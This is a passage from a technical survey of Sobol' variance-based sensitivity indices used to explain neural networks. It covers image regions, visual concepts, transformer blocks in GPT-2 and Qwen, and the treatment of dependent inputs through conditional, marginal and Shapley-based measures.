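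The chosen ranges now take the place of the mask distribution. Bahr and colleagues let brightness vary from zero to twice the original, rotation by up to 30 degrees either way and tilt by up to 20. At zero brightness the image is black, so a range without such dark images would probably give brightness a lower index. They also converted the class probability $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$ before fitting the surrogate, because polynomials can take values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The indices therefore describe the variance on that scale, where a change in $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 is larger than a change from 0.50 to 0.60.

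The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an index of 0.03 each, but its table lists 0.03 as the index of their interaction. Their first-order indices are 0.171 and 0.110. The surrogate's relative error was 0.23 for the car emblems, four times as large as for the weld, so it is less certain that the interaction of brightness and rotation matters most for the emblems. Bahr and colleagues also leave open whether indices for one photograph hold for others. A factory would need to repeat the analysis on many images before relying on the indices.

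### Later benchmarks

More recent comparisons often leave out the Sobol' method or include only its relatives. *Less is More* (2025), for example, includes HSIC. It presents a method that searches for a small set of regions sufficient for the prediction, and tests it on models that connect images with text. On one of these, LanguageBind, the method improved on HSIC by 43.9% in deletion and 48.8% in insertion.

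*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) provides evidence that masking methods tend to agree. It scores people's clicks on images against RISE heatmaps and checks the result with HSIC. The peak of the HSIC map usually fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map, with median scores between 0.889 and 0.949 out of 1. This agreement makes it less likely that a highlighted region is an artifact of one formula, but it can't rule out errors that come from hiding parts of an image, since both methods do that.

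The 2021 image experiments used only convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods. Many current vision models are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including RISE and occlusion but not the Sobol' method, on eight networks of both kinds. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. High pointing scores based on boxes were also misleading. With exact object outlines instead of boxes, much of the apparent advantage of the Grad-CAM family disappeared. The near-tie between Grad-CAM and the Sobol' method in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about how precisely either locates an object.

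Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One possible explanation he considers is that a heatmap shows where the important evidence is but not what the network recognises there. This led him to score concepts instead of regions.

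## Scoring concepts and internal components

Total-effect indices can also score quantities inside a network. Researchers have applied them to the strengths of visual concepts in image classifiers and to the outputs of individual blocks in language models.

### Concepts as inputs

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of nonnegative numbers called activations, and a head, which turns the activations into class scores. Their method then takes four steps:

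1. Collect the images that the network assigns to one class and cut them into crops.
2. Run the crops through the encoder and store the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop.
3. Find two smaller nonnegative matrices such that $A \approx UW^\top$. Each column of $W$ is a direction in the space of activations, called a concept, and $U$ lists how strongly each crop expresses each concept.
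4. Multiply the strengths by random masks, rebuild the activations, run the head on them and compute the total-effect index of each concept.

People interpret a concept by looking at the crops that express it most strongly. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The factorization finds jeans because they recur in the photographs, whether or not the network uses them to recognise a chain saw. The index is meant to measure how much the network relies on each concept.

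Step 4 masks concepts in the same way as image regions, with independent mask values between 0 and 1. A value of zero removes the concept, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline colour. The calculation also takes little compute because it reruns only the head. With 25 concepts and $N = 32$, the radial design takes 832 of these runs per image.

Fel and colleagues compared the index with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an older method that uses the derivative of the class score in the direction of the concept. On more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of total-effect index than in order of TCAV score, and it also rose faster when they added concepts by total-effect index.

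They also tested whether the explanations help people. Participants studied some of a network's predictions with explanations, then guessed its predictions on new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations.

| Task | Best heatmap method | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
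| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped participants a great deal on the first task, where the network had a bias for them to discover, but did not help on the third. The study provides little evidence about the index itself, because no group saw the same concepts ranked another way.

### The index with a linear head

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat concept scoring as ordinary attribution with concept strengths as the inputs. They compared eight scoring methods at different depths of a ResNet50, and the scores were most faithful near the end of the network. In the last layer before the class scores, the score for a class is a linear function of the strengths:

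$$y = b + \sum_i c_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the image and $c_i$ is its weight. Fel and colleagues prove that four methods, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, then give the best possible order for deletion and insertion. The total-effect index is not among the four. As with image regions, for a linear function it is proportional to the square of each contribution $c_i u_i$, so it ignores whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

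Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and $-4$ to the score. Their indices are 0.31, 0.14 and 0.55, so a deletion test removes the third concept first and the score goes up. The signed variant of the index would correct the order.

A linear function also has no interactions, so the total-effect index equals the first-order index. A user could get the same information by removing each of the 25 concepts once, which takes 26 runs of the head instead of 832. The comparison with TCAV doesn't contradict this, because TCAV is a weak baseline when the head is linear. The derivative for concept $i$ is then $c_i$ in every image, regardless of how strongly the image expresses the concept. Total-effect indices are more useful for concepts from earlier layers, or when the output is a probability instead of a raw score.

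### Concepts that preserve the prediction

The factorization is only approximate, so the indices describe how the head responds to rebuilt activations, which may differ from how it responds to the real ones. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. From CRAFT's rebuilt activations, the head classified only 40% of the images of trains correctly.

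FACE keeps CRAFT's Sobol' scoring but changes the factorization. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities from the original and rebuilt activations. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Bhusal and colleagues extracted 25 concepts per class from two convolutional networks. They used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five COCO classes and 4,000 from four classes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Their deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as they remove concepts in order of importance, so a higher score is better here. These are the results for ResNet-34.

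| | KL divergence, CRAFT | KL divergence, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

Both methods use the same index, so the improvement comes from the concepts. It's less clear that the penalty is responsible. Bhusal and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO. In a separate test on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 both at that value and at $10^{-25}$, where the penalty has practically no effect. The starting point of the optimisation seems to matter more. For the class "golf", a random start lowered the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39.

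The choice of concepts can change the explanation as much as the choice of grid changes a heatmap. For photographs of rabbits, the concept with the highest index was the head in CRAFT and the fur in FACE. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

### Swapping parts of a transformer

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) score the components of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token. Each layer updates that vector by adding the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers and therefore 24 blocks.

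Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD), measures an output $Y$, the model's raw score for the correct next token minus its score for a wrong one. For each prompt it picks a donor, one of the ten prompts most similar in $Y$ and in how much each layer contributes to the output. At the prompt's last token, it replaces one block's output with the donor's and lets the later layers run as usual. It then repeats the run with zeros in place of the donor's values. Each intervention gets a score in the form of the Jansen estimator:

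$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The contrast $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$ is positive if the wrong content does more damage than no content. With 500 prompts and 24 blocks, the method takes 24,500 model runs.

A linear example shows what the contrast measures. Suppose a block adds an amount to $Y$ that has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across prompts. Swapping in the amount from an unrelated prompt gives a mean squared change of $2v$, and zeroing gives $v + m^2$. Hence

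$$\delta = \frac{v - m^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The contrast is positive when the block's contribution varies a lot across prompts relative to its average size. Guo and colleagues call such a block a content channel. They call a block with a negative contrast a substrate, meaning that later layers depend on its output but that the output carries little prompt-specific information.

### The first MLP block in factual recall

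The main test uses CounterFact, a collection of factual statements to complete. GPT-2 small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP block's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th in the model's ranking.

Over 500 pairs of prompts, the first MLP block had the highest swap score of the 24 blocks, at 0.181 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.24), while the attention block in the tenth layer scored 0.044. The first MLP block's swap score was 2.31 times its zero score, and its contrast was 0.103. Three standard methods ranked it much lower: zero ablation 9th, direct logit attribution (the block's direct contribution to the answer's score) 11th, and the gradient-based AtP* 13th.

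Guo and colleagues conclude that deletion-based methods underrate blocks that carry content, but the difference in rank may have more to do with how changes in $Y$ are averaged than with swapping. When they replaced each block's output with its average over all prompts and measured the mean squared change, the first MLP block again ranked first. The zero-ablation ranking in their pruning test instead uses the average drop in $Y$, so rises and falls cancel out. If the main comparison uses the same definition, a block that raises $Y$ on some prompts and lowers it on others will rank low whatever replaces its output.

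To find out what information the block carries, they chose donors with either the same subject or the same relation (such as "is a citizen of"), with 141 pairs per condition.

| Donor | First MLP block | Attention block, tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | Little change |

The first MLP block therefore responds mainly to the relation, and the later attention block mainly to the subject. The MLP block may respond to the relation simply because the swap takes place at the prompt's last token, and prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, such as "by" or "in". After so little processing, the block's output may mostly reflect that word.

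The result also varies between relations. The swap score was 0.93 for "owned by", the relation in the Yahoo example, but at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations tested.

The second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 28 layers and 56 blocks. Its first MLP block also had a positive contrast, with a swap score 5.37 times its zero score. This ratio can't exceed 2 in the linear example, so the block's effect is probably far from linear. The first attention block had the highest swap score and a strongly negative contrast. Early layers matter in both models, but Qwen's top-ranked block is a substrate by the method's definition.

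Guo and colleagues also ran 500 pairs on each of two other tasks, and the results show that a block's role depends on the task. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people and the model must work out which of them receives something. The attention blocks in the tenth and eleventh layers of GPT-2 small had the largest contrasts, 0.446 and 0.237, while the first MLP block's was $-0.122$. In induction, where the model continues a repeated sequence, late attention blocks again had the largest contrasts among the blocks with valid scores.

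### How close the scores are to Sobol' indices

The swap score has the same formula as a total-effect index, but the result is a total-effect index only if the new value is drawn independently from the block's own distribution, the other inputs stay fixed, and all the inputs are independent.

The method chooses a matched donor for its similarity to the original prompt, so the donor is not an independent draw. This made little difference in practice. The first MLP block scored 0.202 with random donors and 0.181 with matched ones. Zeroing a block does not sample from its distribution. A block that writes the same vector for every prompt has a Sobol' index of zero, but zeroing it could change the output by any amount.

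The other blocks don't stay fixed either, since the later ones recompute their outputs after a swap. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by holding the late blocks at their original outputs, which removed 82% of the mean squared change from swapping the first MLP block. That would lower the block's score from 0.18 to about 0.03. They reasonably interpret this as evidence that later layers process the swapped content. It also means that most of the score comes from changes that a total-effect index for the block would exclude.

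A true index can't exceed 1, but these scores can. If zeroing a block always lowers $Y$ by 3 and the variance of $Y$ is 4, the zero score is $9/8$. Guo and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range, and don't interpret the affected block. In GPT-2 small, scores exceeded 1 in 3 of 72 cases (24 blocks on three tasks), all in the first layer. In one induction example, swapping the first MLP block moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th in the model's ranking.

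A score below 1 doesn't guarantee that the intervention was realistic. For example, replacing the first MLP block's output with random noise, an unrealistic intervention, gave a score of only 0.101.

Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the swap score and the Sobol' index that would result if every block's output varied independently. The bound adds two errors. The first is the gap between the output after a real swap and the output if only that block had changed. The second reflects how much the dependence between blocks alters the output variance and the mean squared change. The bound is larger when the output can take extreme values and smaller when its variance is high. Choosing similar donors can reduce the first error but not the second.

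The bound held in tests on a small artificial network, but it is probably too loose to be useful for GPT-2. If holding the late blocks fixed approximates the ideal intervention, the first error is at least a third of the standard deviation of $Y$. The bound multiplies this error by 16 and by the largest possible size of $Y$, then divides by the variance. Assuming the variance would be similar with independent blocks, the bound is above 5, although the index lies between 0 and 1.

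The scores can still be useful as measures of what a swap does. In a pruning test on 500 factual prompts, Guo and colleagues kept a few top-ranked blocks, zeroed the rest at the last token, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. The intact model preferred the correct answer 91.2% of the time. With two blocks left, the model did so 70.0% of the time under the swap ranking and 57.4% under the zero-ablation ranking. With four blocks, the zero-ablation ranking was slightly ahead, at 78.0% to 75.4%, and with eight the two were almost equal.

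## Dependent inputs

The columns of a table, the pixels of a photograph and the words of a sentence depend on one another, as do the blocks of a language model. Random masks are independent by construction, but anyone who wants indices for the inputs themselves must decide what those indices should mean when the inputs are dependent.

### Two correlated inputs

Let $f = X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs have standard normal distributions and their correlation is $r$. The output variance is $1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1+r)$. If we know $X_1$, the best guess of $X_2$ is $rX_1$, so the average output is $(1+r)X_1$, which has variance $(1+r)^2$. If we know $X_2$ instead, $X_1$ still varies, with variance $1-r^2$. Hence

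$$S_1 = \frac{(1+r)^2}{2(1+r)} = \frac{1+r}{2}, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1-r^2}{2(1+r)} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Without correlation, the first-order and total-effect indices of $X_1$ are both 0.5. At $r = 0.8$, its first-order index rises to 0.9 because $X_1$ also carries information about $X_2$. Its total-effect index falls to 0.1 because most of the variation in $X_1$ can already be predicted from $X_2$. The indices of $X_2$ are the same as those of $X_1$.

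Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, point out that both indices can still be interpreted as reductions in variance when the inputs are dependent. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, give another interpretation of $T_i$ that does not require independence. It is the squared error, as a share of the variance, of the best approximation to $f$ that does not use $X_i$. In the example, the best approximation without $X_1$ is $1.8X_2$, and its squared error is 10% of the variance.

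*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) explains that when inputs are dependent, the ANOVA decomposition of $f$ is no longer unique, and the output variance includes covariances between terms that cannot be assigned to any single subset of inputs. The total index can therefore be smaller than the first-order index, and the sum of the total indices (0.2 in the example) is no longer the mean dimension.

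Deleting inputs also becomes riskier, because a group's index can now exceed the sum of its members' indices. In the example, the indices add up to 0.2, but deleting both inputs leaves none of the output variance explained. The user has to delete one input at a time and recompute the indices, since $X_2$ has an index of 1 once $X_1$ is gone.

### Two questions, two total indices

The Jansen estimator redraws $X_i$ while holding the other inputs fixed. With dependent inputs, there are two distributions from which to redraw it. The conditional total index uses the distribution of $X_i$ given the other inputs, and it equals the $T_i$ computed above. The marginal total index uses the overall distribution of $X_i$, whatever the other inputs are:

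$$T_i^{\text{mar}} = \frac{E\big[(f(X_i, X_{-i}) - f(X_i', X_{-i}))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $X_i'$ is independent of everything else. For $X_1 + X_2$, half the mean squared change is 1 at any correlation, so the marginal index is $1/(2(1+r))$, or 0.28 at $r = 0.8$. At $r = -0.8$ it is 2.5, so it is not a share of the variance.

The conditional index measures what an input adds once the others are known, while the marginal index shows whether the model uses the input. The difference is clearest when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies of each other. The four networks in the table then give the same output on every real case.

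| Network computes | Marginal index of $X_1$ | Marginal index of $X_2$ | Conditional index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $101X_1 - 100X_2$ | 10,201 | 10,000 | 0 |

The conditional index correctly indicates that either input is dispensable, but it doesn't distinguish the first network from the second. The marginal index does, but only by using inputs that never occur, and the last row shows how large it can become as a result.

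Exact copies are an extreme case. Bénard and colleagues prove that the two kinds of index are zero for the same inputs if every combination of input values has positive density. Near-copies satisfy that condition, but their two indices can still differ greatly. Suppose a bank's network outputs $X_1$, a forbidden characteristic, and $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.99 with a permitted input $X_2$. The conditional index of $X_1$ is $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$, while its marginal index is 1. An auditor checking whether the network uses the forbidden input needs the marginal index.

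Permutation importance likewise measures the marginal total index when a feature is shuffled freely, and the conditional one when the shuffling preserves its dependence on the other inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, under the same conditions on the loss and the model as before.

Interactions make the marginal index harder to interpret. Bénard and colleagues split the mean squared change in the output under ordinary shuffling into three parts. The first is the conditional index times the output variance. The second is the average variance of the output when $X_i$ follows its overall distribution and the other inputs stay fixed. The third is the mean squared change that shuffling causes in the average output at fixed values of the other inputs. For $f = X_1X_2$ with $r = 0.8$, the three parts are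 0.36, 1 and 1.92. Bénard and colleagues say the third part has no clear interpretation, but it makes up more than half of the total in this example.

If the function has no interactions, the marginal index simplifies to the variance of the input's own term divided by the output variance. Bénard and colleagues consider it quite relevant in that case for ranking inputs for interpretation, because an input's index is not lowered when it resembles another input.

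### Off-distribution inputs

Redrawing an input from its marginal distribution produces combinations of values that are absent from the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Shuffling one of two strongly correlated inputs often produces combinations that are rare in real data. If two normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, their difference is more than three standard deviations from zero in 0.3% of real cases. After one of them is shuffled, the difference is that large in about 34% of cases. Training does little to constrain the network's output for these combinations, so a large part of the score may depend on arbitrary behaviour.

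Hooker and Mentch simulated a linear function of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two inputs were dependent, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. For a linear function, permutation importance depends only on an input's coefficient and its spread, so the first five inputs should be equally important. They were in fitted linear models. But in random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units, trained on 2,000 cases, permutation importance ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three with a coefficient of 1, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. More training data weakened the effect and, at low correlations, removed it.

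Hooker and Mentch traced the error in a smaller simulation, where the output depended only on $X_1$ but $X_2$ was strongly correlated with $X_1$. The 100 networks they trained disagreed much more in regions far from the data than close to it. Shuffling $X_2$ moves cases into those distant regions, so an irrelevant input can look important because of chance variation in training.

Some networks do extrapolate well, however. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input experiment, their network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, and its mean squared error was about equal to the variance of the noise. Shuffling gave the correlated inputs roughly the same importance as if they had been independent, which is the correct marginal value. Only their random forest exaggerated the importance of these inputs. The network probably did well because it had learned something very close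 to the true function, which is linear and so extrapolates correctly, but few users of attribution methods can count on this.

Borgonovo and colleagues also used the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. A linear regression with pairwise interactions predicted prices well, with a test $R^2$ of about 0.92. Yet shuffling one feature, ZN, raised the squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices (84). When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72. SHAP values for the same model had the same problem. For one house with a market value of 8.8 (the average is 22.5), the calculation included a predicted price of about $-1{,}000$.

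A small neural network on the same data gave less extreme results. RAD and TAX ranked highest under both kinds of shuffling, but RAD was about four times as important under ordinary shuffling as under restricted shuffling. A gap that size can arise without extrapolation error. In a linear model, which has no such error, the marginal index is $1/(1-R_i^2)$ times the conditional one, where $R_i^2$ is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs explain. An $R_i^2$ of 0.75 would therefore produce the same factor of four. A better check for extrapolation is to compare the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the regression, because predictions far outside the original range are a clear warning.

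With images, the marginal index can still be more informative than the conditional one. A pixel's neighbours nearly determine its value, so conditional indices would probably be small everywhere and show little. Hahn and colleagues computed the marginal index for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, by replacing one pixel's value with its value in another photograph. The altered images are unrealistic, since each contains one pixel of the wrong colour, but the index was largest for pixels near the centre and close to zero for those near the border. The band of unimportant border pixels was wider for LeNet, a small network, than for the deeper DenseNet and ResNet.

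### Estimating the conditional index

Conditional redrawing keeps the inputs realistic, but it can rank an input below one with a smaller coefficient. In the ten-input simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values of twice the unnormalized conditional index. For the two correlated inputs, which have a coefficient of 1, this value fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation parameter rose from 0 to 0.9. That put them below an input with a coefficient of 0.5, which scored 0.044. The index correctly measures what each input adds, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of what the model uses.

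The user also needs to know how each input depends on the others. The leave-one-covariate-out method avoids estimating this dependence by retraining the model without the input. It requires a new training run for every input, and the result describes the data more than the original network, since the new network may learn to rely on a near-copy that the original ignored. Hooker and Mentch did something similar with data on hourly bicycle rentals, shuffling a feature and then training a new random forest. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because the other 13 features carry much of the same information.

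For random forests, Bénard and colleagues devised the Sobol-MDA, which avoids retraining (MDA, or mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance). It ignores all the splits on input $i$ in the existing trees. A case that reaches such a split goes down both branches, and its prediction is the average over the training cases that reach the same set of leaves. The increase in squared error, divided by the variance of the response, estimates the conditional total index. The running time doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas retraining time grows with the square of that number. But the method relies on decision-tree splits, so it can't be applied to a neural network.

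Sobol-CPI can. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, built it from conditional permutation importance (CPI), which shuffles only the part of an input that the others do not predict. It has four steps:

1. Train a simple model to predict $X_i$ from the other inputs, and record its errors.
2. For each test case, add errors from $k$ other cases to the predicted value of $X_i$, which gives $k$ plausible replacements.
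3. Run the main model on each replacement and average the $k$ outputs.
4. Subtract the original loss from the loss of this average, and divide by $1 + 1/k$.

The division in step 4 corrects a bias under squared loss. The average of $k$ outputs varies around the true conditional mean with $1/k$ of the conditional variance, which adds to the error from not knowing $X_i$. With $k = 1$, the correction is the factor of 2 from permutation importance.

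The result measures how much $X_i$ helps to predict the labels. To study the network itself, a user can replace the labels with the network's own outputs. The original loss is then zero, and the result estimates the network's unnormalized conditional index.

Step 2 assumes that the errors have the same distribution for all values of the other inputs. Normally distributed inputs satisfy this, but a yes-or-no input does not. If the model predicts a 30% chance of "yes", adding an error from another case can give a value such as 0.6, which is neither 0 ("no") nor 1 ("yes").

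Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that if an input adds nothing once the others are known, its Sobol-CPI score goes to zero as long as either the main model or the model of the inputs is accurate. The guarantee does not cover the scores of inputs that do matter. Retraining has no such guarantee, because it compares the errors of two separately trained models, which need not cancel. In a test on breast cancer data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial feature that was a noisy function of the real ones, and Sobol-CPI gave it no importance at any level of correlation.

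Borgonovo and colleagues generate plausible replacements differently. They convert each column to normal scores by rank, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert back, which keeps the new values within the column's original range. They prove that the altered data follow the original distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal. The ten-input simulation meets that condition, and there the network's scores nearly matched the correct ones. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that Gaussian methods of this kind perform poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

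The conditional index is worth this effort when the aim is to select inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the index to loss functions other than squared error and describes it as a suitable criterion for variable selection.

### Groups and generalized decompositions

Some researchers have tried to restore the variance decomposition instead of choosing between two total indices. The simplest way is to group dependent inputs so that the groups are independent of one another, then compute an index for each group. In the two-input example, the only group is $\{X_1, X_2\}$, with an index of 1. The method is exact, but Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) object in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* that it does not measure the influence of individual inputs. In a photograph,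 every pixel is likely to depend on many others, so the whole image may have to be one group.

A second approach transforms the inputs one after another into independent ones. It keeps $X_1$ as it is and replaces $X_2$ with the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ does not predict. In the example, whichever input comes first gets 0.9 of the variance and the other gets 0.1. Ehre and colleagues point out that $d$ inputs have $d!$ possible orders, which makes the result ambiguous.

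The usual solution is to order the inputs so that each comes first once and last once. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes the four resulting indices per input. The "full" first-order and total indices, computed with the input first, include its dependence on other inputs. The "independent" first-order and total indices, computed with the input last, exclude this dependence. The independent total index is the same as the conditional total index. This method takes only $d$ orders, but it requires the conditional distributions of the inputs, which are hard to estimate for hundreds of pixels.

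Generalized decompositions keep the original inputs and allow the terms to be correlated. Each term's index is its own variance plus its covariance with the other terms, divided by the output variance. The indices add up to 1, but some can be negative, which makes them hard to explain as shares of the variance. For $f = X_1 + 2X_2$ with $r = -0.8$, the output variance is 1.8. The index of $X_1$ is $(1 - 1.6)/1.8 = -0.33$, and that of $X_2$ is 1.33.

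Iooss and Prieur add that this approach places strong restrictions on the joint distribution of the inputs. Typically, the joint density must everywhere be at least a fixed fraction of the product of the individual densities, so no combination of values can be too much rarer than it would be if the inputs were independent. Even two correlated normal inputs fail this condition. If their correlation is positive, for example, large values of opposite sign become vanishingly rare compared with the independent case. Images and text violate the condition far more severely.

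### Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects

The main advantage of Shapley effects with dependent inputs is that they remain nonnegative and add up to 1. Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate them with overlapping circles. In their example with $r = 0.8$, 10% of the output variance can be explained only by the first input, 10% only by the second, and 80% by either. Both inputs' first-order indices include the shared 80%, their conditional total indices exclude it, and their Shapley effects include half of it each. Each input therefore has a Shapley effect of 0.5, which is below its first-order index and above its total index. With independent inputs, this order is reversed.

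The equal split can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Suppose $f = X_1$, and $X_2$ has correlation $r$ with $X_1$. $X_2$ explains a fraction $r^2$ of the variance if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley effect is the average, $r^2/2$, or 0.32 at $r = 0.8$.

Shapley effects can credit an input that the network doesn't use, which is a defect for some questions but not others. From a high Shapley effect, an auditor can learn that the network's decisions are related to a characteristic, perhaps through a proxy such as a postcode, but not whether the network uses that characteristic. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) lists the positive credit for unused inputs as a limitation, and adds that Shapley effects can't separate interaction from dependence. For instance, both inputs have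 a Shapley effect of 0.5 in $X_1X_2$ with independent inputs and in $X_1 + X_2$ with correlated ones.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) replaces the equal split with a proportional one. With two inputs, each input's share of the variance is proportional to its conditional total index. An input that the model doesn't use then gets a share of 0, and the shares still add up to 1. The table compares all five measures at $r = 0.8$.

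| Measure | $X_1 + X_2$: each input | $X_1$ only: $X_1$ | $X_1$ only: $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Conditional total index | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Marginal total index | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Proportional marginal effects are sensitive to estimation error when inputs are near-copies, although they appear to combine the advantages of both approaches in this table. If $r = 0.99$ in the second model, the conditional indices of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.02 and 0, so an estimation error of 0.01 in the second index would give $X_2$ a third of the variance.

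Both methods are also computationally demanding, because dependence makes the variance explained by each subset of inputs harder to estimate. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both to a model of the radiation doses that organs receive in CT scans. The methods suit such simulations better than networks with hundreds of inputs. Monteiro and colleagues report that existing estimation methods for a related problem, explaining rare failures, typically handle fewer than ten inputs.

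### Removing correlation but not dependence

Hahn and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to try to make image inputs suitable for Sobol' indices. PCA rewrites each image as a list of uncorrelated numbers called components. After training a network, they added a layer in front of it that turns the components back into pixels. The extended network gives the same output for each image as the original, but its inputs are uncorrelated. They then redrew one component at a time and added up the resulting indices to estimate the mean dimension, which they used to compare image networks.

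Uncorrelated inputs can still be dependent, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2$ is $X_1$ multiplied by either $1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated but always have the same absolute value. The function $f = X_1^2 + X_2^2$ has no interactions, so its mean dimension would be 1 if the inputs were independent. Here the output is always $2X_1^2$, which has variance 8. When either input is redrawn on its own, half the mean squared change in the output is 2, so the estimated mean dimension is $(2+2)/8 = 0.5$.

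The same failure appears in the results for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, where Hahn and colleagues estimated the mean dimension of every unit and averaged it over each layer. The first layer, before its activation function, averaged 0.999. This is as expected, because the layer is linear and a linear function of uncorrelated inputs has a mean dimension of exactly 1. In the version with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, the averages for later layers included 0.90, 0.89 and 0.79. These cannot be mean dimensions, because a true mean dimension is at least 1.

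The error can also go the other way. For $X_1 + X_2$, the marginal indices add up to $1/(1+r)$, which is 0.56 at $r = 0.8$ and 5 at $r = -0.8$, so an estimated sum above 1 is not evidence of interactions by itself. Hahn and colleagues still consider the method a viable tool for comparing architectures and tracking a network during training. That is a weaker claim, and it holds only if dependence between components distorts the estimates in similar ways for the networks being compared.

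### Changing the input distribution

A user who allows for dependence also has to estimate it, and small errors in that estimate can change the index substantially. For $X_1 + X_2$, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the conditional total index, from 0.10 to 0.05, but lowers the marginal index only from 0.28 to 0.26.

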